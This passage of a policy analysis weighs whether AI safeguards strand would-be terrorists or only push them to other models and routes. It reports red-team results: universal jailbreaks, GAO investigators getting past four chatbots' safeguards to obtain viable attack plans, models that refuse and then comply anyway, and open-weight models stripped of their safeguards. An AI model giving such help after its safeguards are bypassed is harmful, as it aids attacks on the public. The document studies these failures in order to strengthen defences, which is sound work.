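AI companies keep much of what they know private. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, not typical, and withheld the institutions, countries and organisms in the biological ones. It believes it was the first company to publish evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not say whether they had found and closed Boko Haram's accounts, according to *ИИ учи терористи как да бъдат по-добри*. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert,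 told the Washington Examiner that AI companies may have the suspicious conversations, intelligence agencies the secret reports and researchers the interviews, with nobody able to combine them.

AI companies probably already hold some of the missing evidence. A company that blocks a user for dangerous biology requests could check whether the same person later asked for help with chemical weapons or network intrusion, and several companies could compare their records. No company appears to have published a count of these cases, so even a rough one would be the first direct measurement of how often people refused help with one route try another. It would miss anyone who changed identity, and it would count requests for help rather than working attacks.

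## Would restricting AI close every route at once?

AI companies could also use safeguards to keep attackers out. If attackers on every route depend on the same few AI systems, safeguards on those systems would block all the routes at once, and an attacker who was refused would have no other route to switch to. A chemist and a network intruder may share no suppliers, training or contacts and still rely on the same chatbot. Their dependence on AI would then be a new weakness.

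In the invented example used earlier, restricting AI would close both routes to the novice, who relied on it for each. The trained microbiologist could still mount a biological attack but could no longer switch to cyber. Restricting AI would therefore keep novices out and make it hard again for specialists to switch.

A shared barrier can also fail on every route at once. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI said it had found "universal jailbreaks" in every system it tested. A universal jailbreak overrides safeguards across a range of harmful requests, so a single one could restore AI's help on several routes.

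The argument works only if attackers need AI, the safeguards cover every route about equally well, and no unrestricted system is good enough to replace the restricted ones.

### Can attackers do without AI?

Most attackers so far have managed without AI. Exame's *Uma faca de três gumes* (2026) reports, citing CSIS, that guns, improvised explosives and vehicles accounted for more than 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the past decade. In Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious*, Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, describes the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, which killed 168 people. The men behind it learned what they needed from military training, manuals and a novel.

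These are mostly the weapons that blocked attackers fall back on. For attacks that take more skill, how much attackers depend on AI varies with the route and the person. The ransomware seller in Anthropic's August 2025 report apparently could not have written the program without AI. The biologists in the company's latest report were already trained and seem to have had laboratories, so losing AI would mostly have slowed them down.

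Few novices in the 2025 bench trial completed the core work with or without AI, so even a perfect restriction at that time would have stopped hardly anyone from taking the biological route. Restricting AI's help with biology is mainly a precaution against what newer models can do. In cyber, where AI agents already do most of the work, an effective restriction would stop many more people.

### Which routes do the safeguards cover?

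Biology has some of the strongest protection. Anthropic says its 2025 models were well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, so their safeguards mainly aimed to stop novices recreating known weapons. It can no longer give that assurance, and its recent models, most notably Claude Fable 5, restrict a wide range of biology questions that could serve either medicine or weapons. UK AISI found that experts needed 40 times as long to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. But according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, some kinds of harmful request are much better defended than others, and more capable models do not necessarily have better safeguards.

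Anthropic's best models have strong cyber safeguards, but attackers could often manage without those models. All the intrusions Anthropic described used its less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which were good enough to break into companies. In biology, by contrast, the bird flu researcher who had to use weaker models got mainly clerical help. Guarding only the strongest models therefore protects against an attack route only as long as weaker models offer little help with it.

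Filters for explosives and weapons development are newer, and their task is harder. Even the EU's AI Office, which can fine the providers of AI models, does not govern terrorism and violent extremism as a specific AI risk, according to GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology. Anthropic added monitoring after it banned the weapons developers in its report, but says procurement is particularly hard to detect because each request looks ordinary. A filter can recognise a question about making a bomb much more easily than it can tell whether a request for a price quote is part of a missile project.

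Brobst thinks AI companies have the wrong priorities. They hire specialists in weapons of mass destruction, repeatedly discuss those weapons in their risk reports and fund outside work on them, but he sees relatively little similar effort on guns and explosives, which kill thousands of people every year. He wants companies to give conventional threats similar importance, work with police and intelligence agencies to identify suspicious accounts, and strengthen safeguards against AI help with conventional weapons, especially with translating technical manuals and designing replacement parts.

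Brobst's main evidence is that similar attacks differ enormously in how many people they kill. The Boston Marathon bombers used cruder instructions than the Oklahoma City bombers and killed far fewer people. He attributes the difference largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI could improve. The comparison is suggestive, though the attackers' aims and resources also differed. If he is right, AI could make the usual fallback deadlier, and an attacker who settled for a bomb instead of a biological weapon would lose less than the stranding argument assumes.

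### Two tests of the gaps

In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based non-profit organisation, published *AI Terrorism Blind Spot*, a test of 27 models. It reported that about a third of the responses gave a would-be attacker usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. The models fully refused 57 per cent of requests. In another 15 per cent, they began by refusing but then supplied the content.

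The models refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and acquiring firearms. The firearms result resembles one in Jewish Insider's *ADL study finds leading AI models generate extremist content after antisemitic prompts* (2025), where a prompt about home-made guns and silencers produced dangerous content 68 per cent of the time. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, also reports that the models complied with about two thirds of requests about operational security and planning by AI agents, help that could be useful on any route.

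The low figure for edged weapons hardly matters to the argument about switching, because attackers don't need a chatbot's help to use a knife. The low figure for chemical weapons matters more, because someone refused help with explosives might still get help with a crude chemical weapon. However, improvised chemical weapons have rarely caused mass casualties, and the published figures do not show how the same models would handle requests about the most dangerous pathogens.

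Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, regards the results as a lower bound, because the testers asked single questions and covered only 26 of about 150 kinds of misuse. But 23 of the 27 models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and some were small, so the averages are a poor guide to the chatbots most people use. Claude was among the safest models in the test, and the two from the French company Mistral were among the least safe.

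The US Government Accountability Office tested four of the most widely used chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, in the spring of 2026 and published the results in November. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that investigators randomly assigned two chatbots to a mass-casualty bombing and two to an attack on the electrical grid. Safeguards on all four hindered the investigators, but they bypassed them and obtained usable information from each chatbot in under 12 hours. The GAO consulted experts and judged the resulting plans largely viable.

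FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that one company said its model had answered about a third of more than 300 prompts harmlessly, refused another third and steered the rest towards something less harmful, but the investigators still got what they wanted. A model that stops most harmful requests can still leave a route open, because a patient attacker needs only a few useful answers.

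The test does not show how much AI contributed to the plans, because the investigators also used outside sources and their own experience, and had no comparison group using ordinary web search. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that some answers contained inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers. OpenAI later reran the requests behind 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more of them, but nobody outside the company checked that result.

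Both scenarios involved conventional attacks. The grid scenario involved drones or firearms, according to AP's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026), so it did not test safeguards against hacking. The GAO's findings support Brobst's complaint about conventional weapons but do not show how well the same chatbots guard against biological, chemical and cyber attacks.

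### What happens when one model refuses?

A user refused by one model can ask another. This is also a form of substitution, and it is far easier than changing weapons because almost everything a user learns about working with one chatbot applies to the next. Boko Haram used several chatbots. Anthropic's report describes a platform for life scientists that sent refused requests to a competitor's model and was back within days of a ban.

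Commercial chatbots also differ widely in what they refuse. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes a test in which Meta AI assisted in 97 per cent of responses and Perplexity in 100 per cent, while Claude discouraged violence 76 per cent of the time.

Because of these differences, an average refusal rate overstates the barrier. If five models were asked the same question and each refused independently at the average rate in the July test, the chance that all five would refuse is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, for explosives and (1/3)⁵, or about 0.4 per cent, for improvised chemical weapons. The true chances are higher because real models tend to refuse the same blatant requests, but the barrier is still only about as strong as the most permissive model that can give a useful answer.

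Open-weight models are the hardest to restrict. A company can watch how people use a closed model, close accounts or withdraw the model, but it cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Users can also strip out the model's safeguards. In July, two stripped models complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that all 13 stripped models failed when Tech Against Terrorism tested 134 models in October.

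Of the 134 models, 81 gave at least one complete answer, 51 gave useful advice and two passed provisionally. Even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject was enough for a model to fail, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. The test measured whether a model provided what the user asked for, not whether anyone could act on it. Apart from one extremist chatbot, Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models.

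An unrestricted model also has to be capable enough. One of the stripped models in the October test was a small Meta model from 2024, which could not replace a frontier system on a hard task. Stripping can also make a model perform worse. The largest open-weight models need far more computing power than an individual has at home, so most users would depend on a hosting company that could check its customers. Hadley wants hosting companies to make these checks, and wants developers to test how easily a model's safeguards can be removed before releasing it.

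The capability gap between open and closed models is closing, however. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), computer scientist Stephen Casper said that open models reliably stay about six months behind closed ones. He expected an open model to match the cyber abilities of Mythos or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. In July, government evaluators in Britain and the United States found that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, got on average about halfway through a simulated attack that the best American models nearly completed.

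Open models may already have caught up on easier tasks. War on the Rocks (2026) argues that freely available models will drive many of the risks that fall short of catastrophe, because they are highly effective despite being less powerful than the best systems. This is a problem for Brobst's third proposal. Translating a manual does not require a frontier model, so a filter on the leading chatbots would inconvenience many legitimate users while a determined attacker used something else. Restrictions on frontier AI stay effective longest for tasks that only frontier AI can do, which for now probably means advanced biology and attacks on well-defended networks.

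### Three ways to spend a defender's effort

Defenders could guard the most harmful route first, control materials on each route, or guard access to AI across all of them. An invented example shows how the strategies differ. Suppose there are 380 would-be attackers:

- 10 microbiologists can use the biological route, and 5 of them can also use the cyber route with AI.
- 20 chemists can use the chemical route, and 10 of them can also use the cyber route with AI.
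- 50 trained intruders can use the cyber route without AI.
- 300 newcomers can use only the cyber route, and only with AI.

Assume, generously, that all three routes offer comparable harm, so that blocked attackers are stranded only if they have none of the three left.

| Strategy (invented example) | Blocked on at least one route | Stranded | Stranding rate | Still able to attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
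| Close the biological route | 10 | 5 | 50% | 375 |
| Control biological and chemical materials | 30 | 15 | 50% | 365 |
| Restrict AI, with no adequate substitute | 315 | 300 | 95% | 80 |
| Restrict AI, with an adequate substitute | 0 | 0 | None blocked | 380 |
| Control materials and restrict AI, with no adequate substitute | 330 | 330 | 100% | 50 |

Restricting AI has the highest stranding rate of the three if it works, and achieves nothing if attackers have an adequate substitute. Material controls strand fewer people, but their effect does not depend on what the latest open model can do. Together, the two measures strand all 30 specialists instead of 15, because those who lose their own route can no longer use AI to switch to cyberattacks.

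In this example, an AI company has to refuse help with hacking to keep a microbiologist from switching. A filter that covered only biology would block nobody here, because the microbiologists need no help with their own subject. Biology filters matter for limiting entry, that is, for keeping newcomers off the biological route.

The table counts people, but the case for guarding biology first depends on how many deaths each person could cause. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models a scenario in which AI enables an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15 to 1 per cent, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Those figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The estimates depend heavily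 on expert judgement, but even if they were several times too high, the 10 microbiologists in the example could matter more than the 300 newcomers.

Expert forecasts also support combining defences. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI reached certain capabilities. With both safeguards on closed models and compulsory screening of DNA orders, the median estimate was 0.4 per cent. These are opinions about events that have never happened, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

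Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) similarly concludes from the GAO's test that the importance of a chatbot's weak safeguards depends on the defences behind them, most of which are unfinished. AI restrictions could give time to finish some of them. For instance, the American policy on synthetic DNA does not take full effect until October 2027, so a six-month lead over open models would cover only part of the wait.

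*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, Harvard Belfer Center, October 2026) makes nine testable predictions about the first such attack by cyber, biological or chemical means. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that the attack would probably use either a poorly safeguarded closed model or an open-weight one. If so, further work on the best-protected chatbots would do little to prevent it, and defenders would gain more by raising the weakest companies' standards and testing open models before release.

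Casper counts an event as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack could pass the financial threshold without killing anyone. The first major event could therefore be a cyberattack, a route with almost no material controls, even if the biological filters worked as intended.
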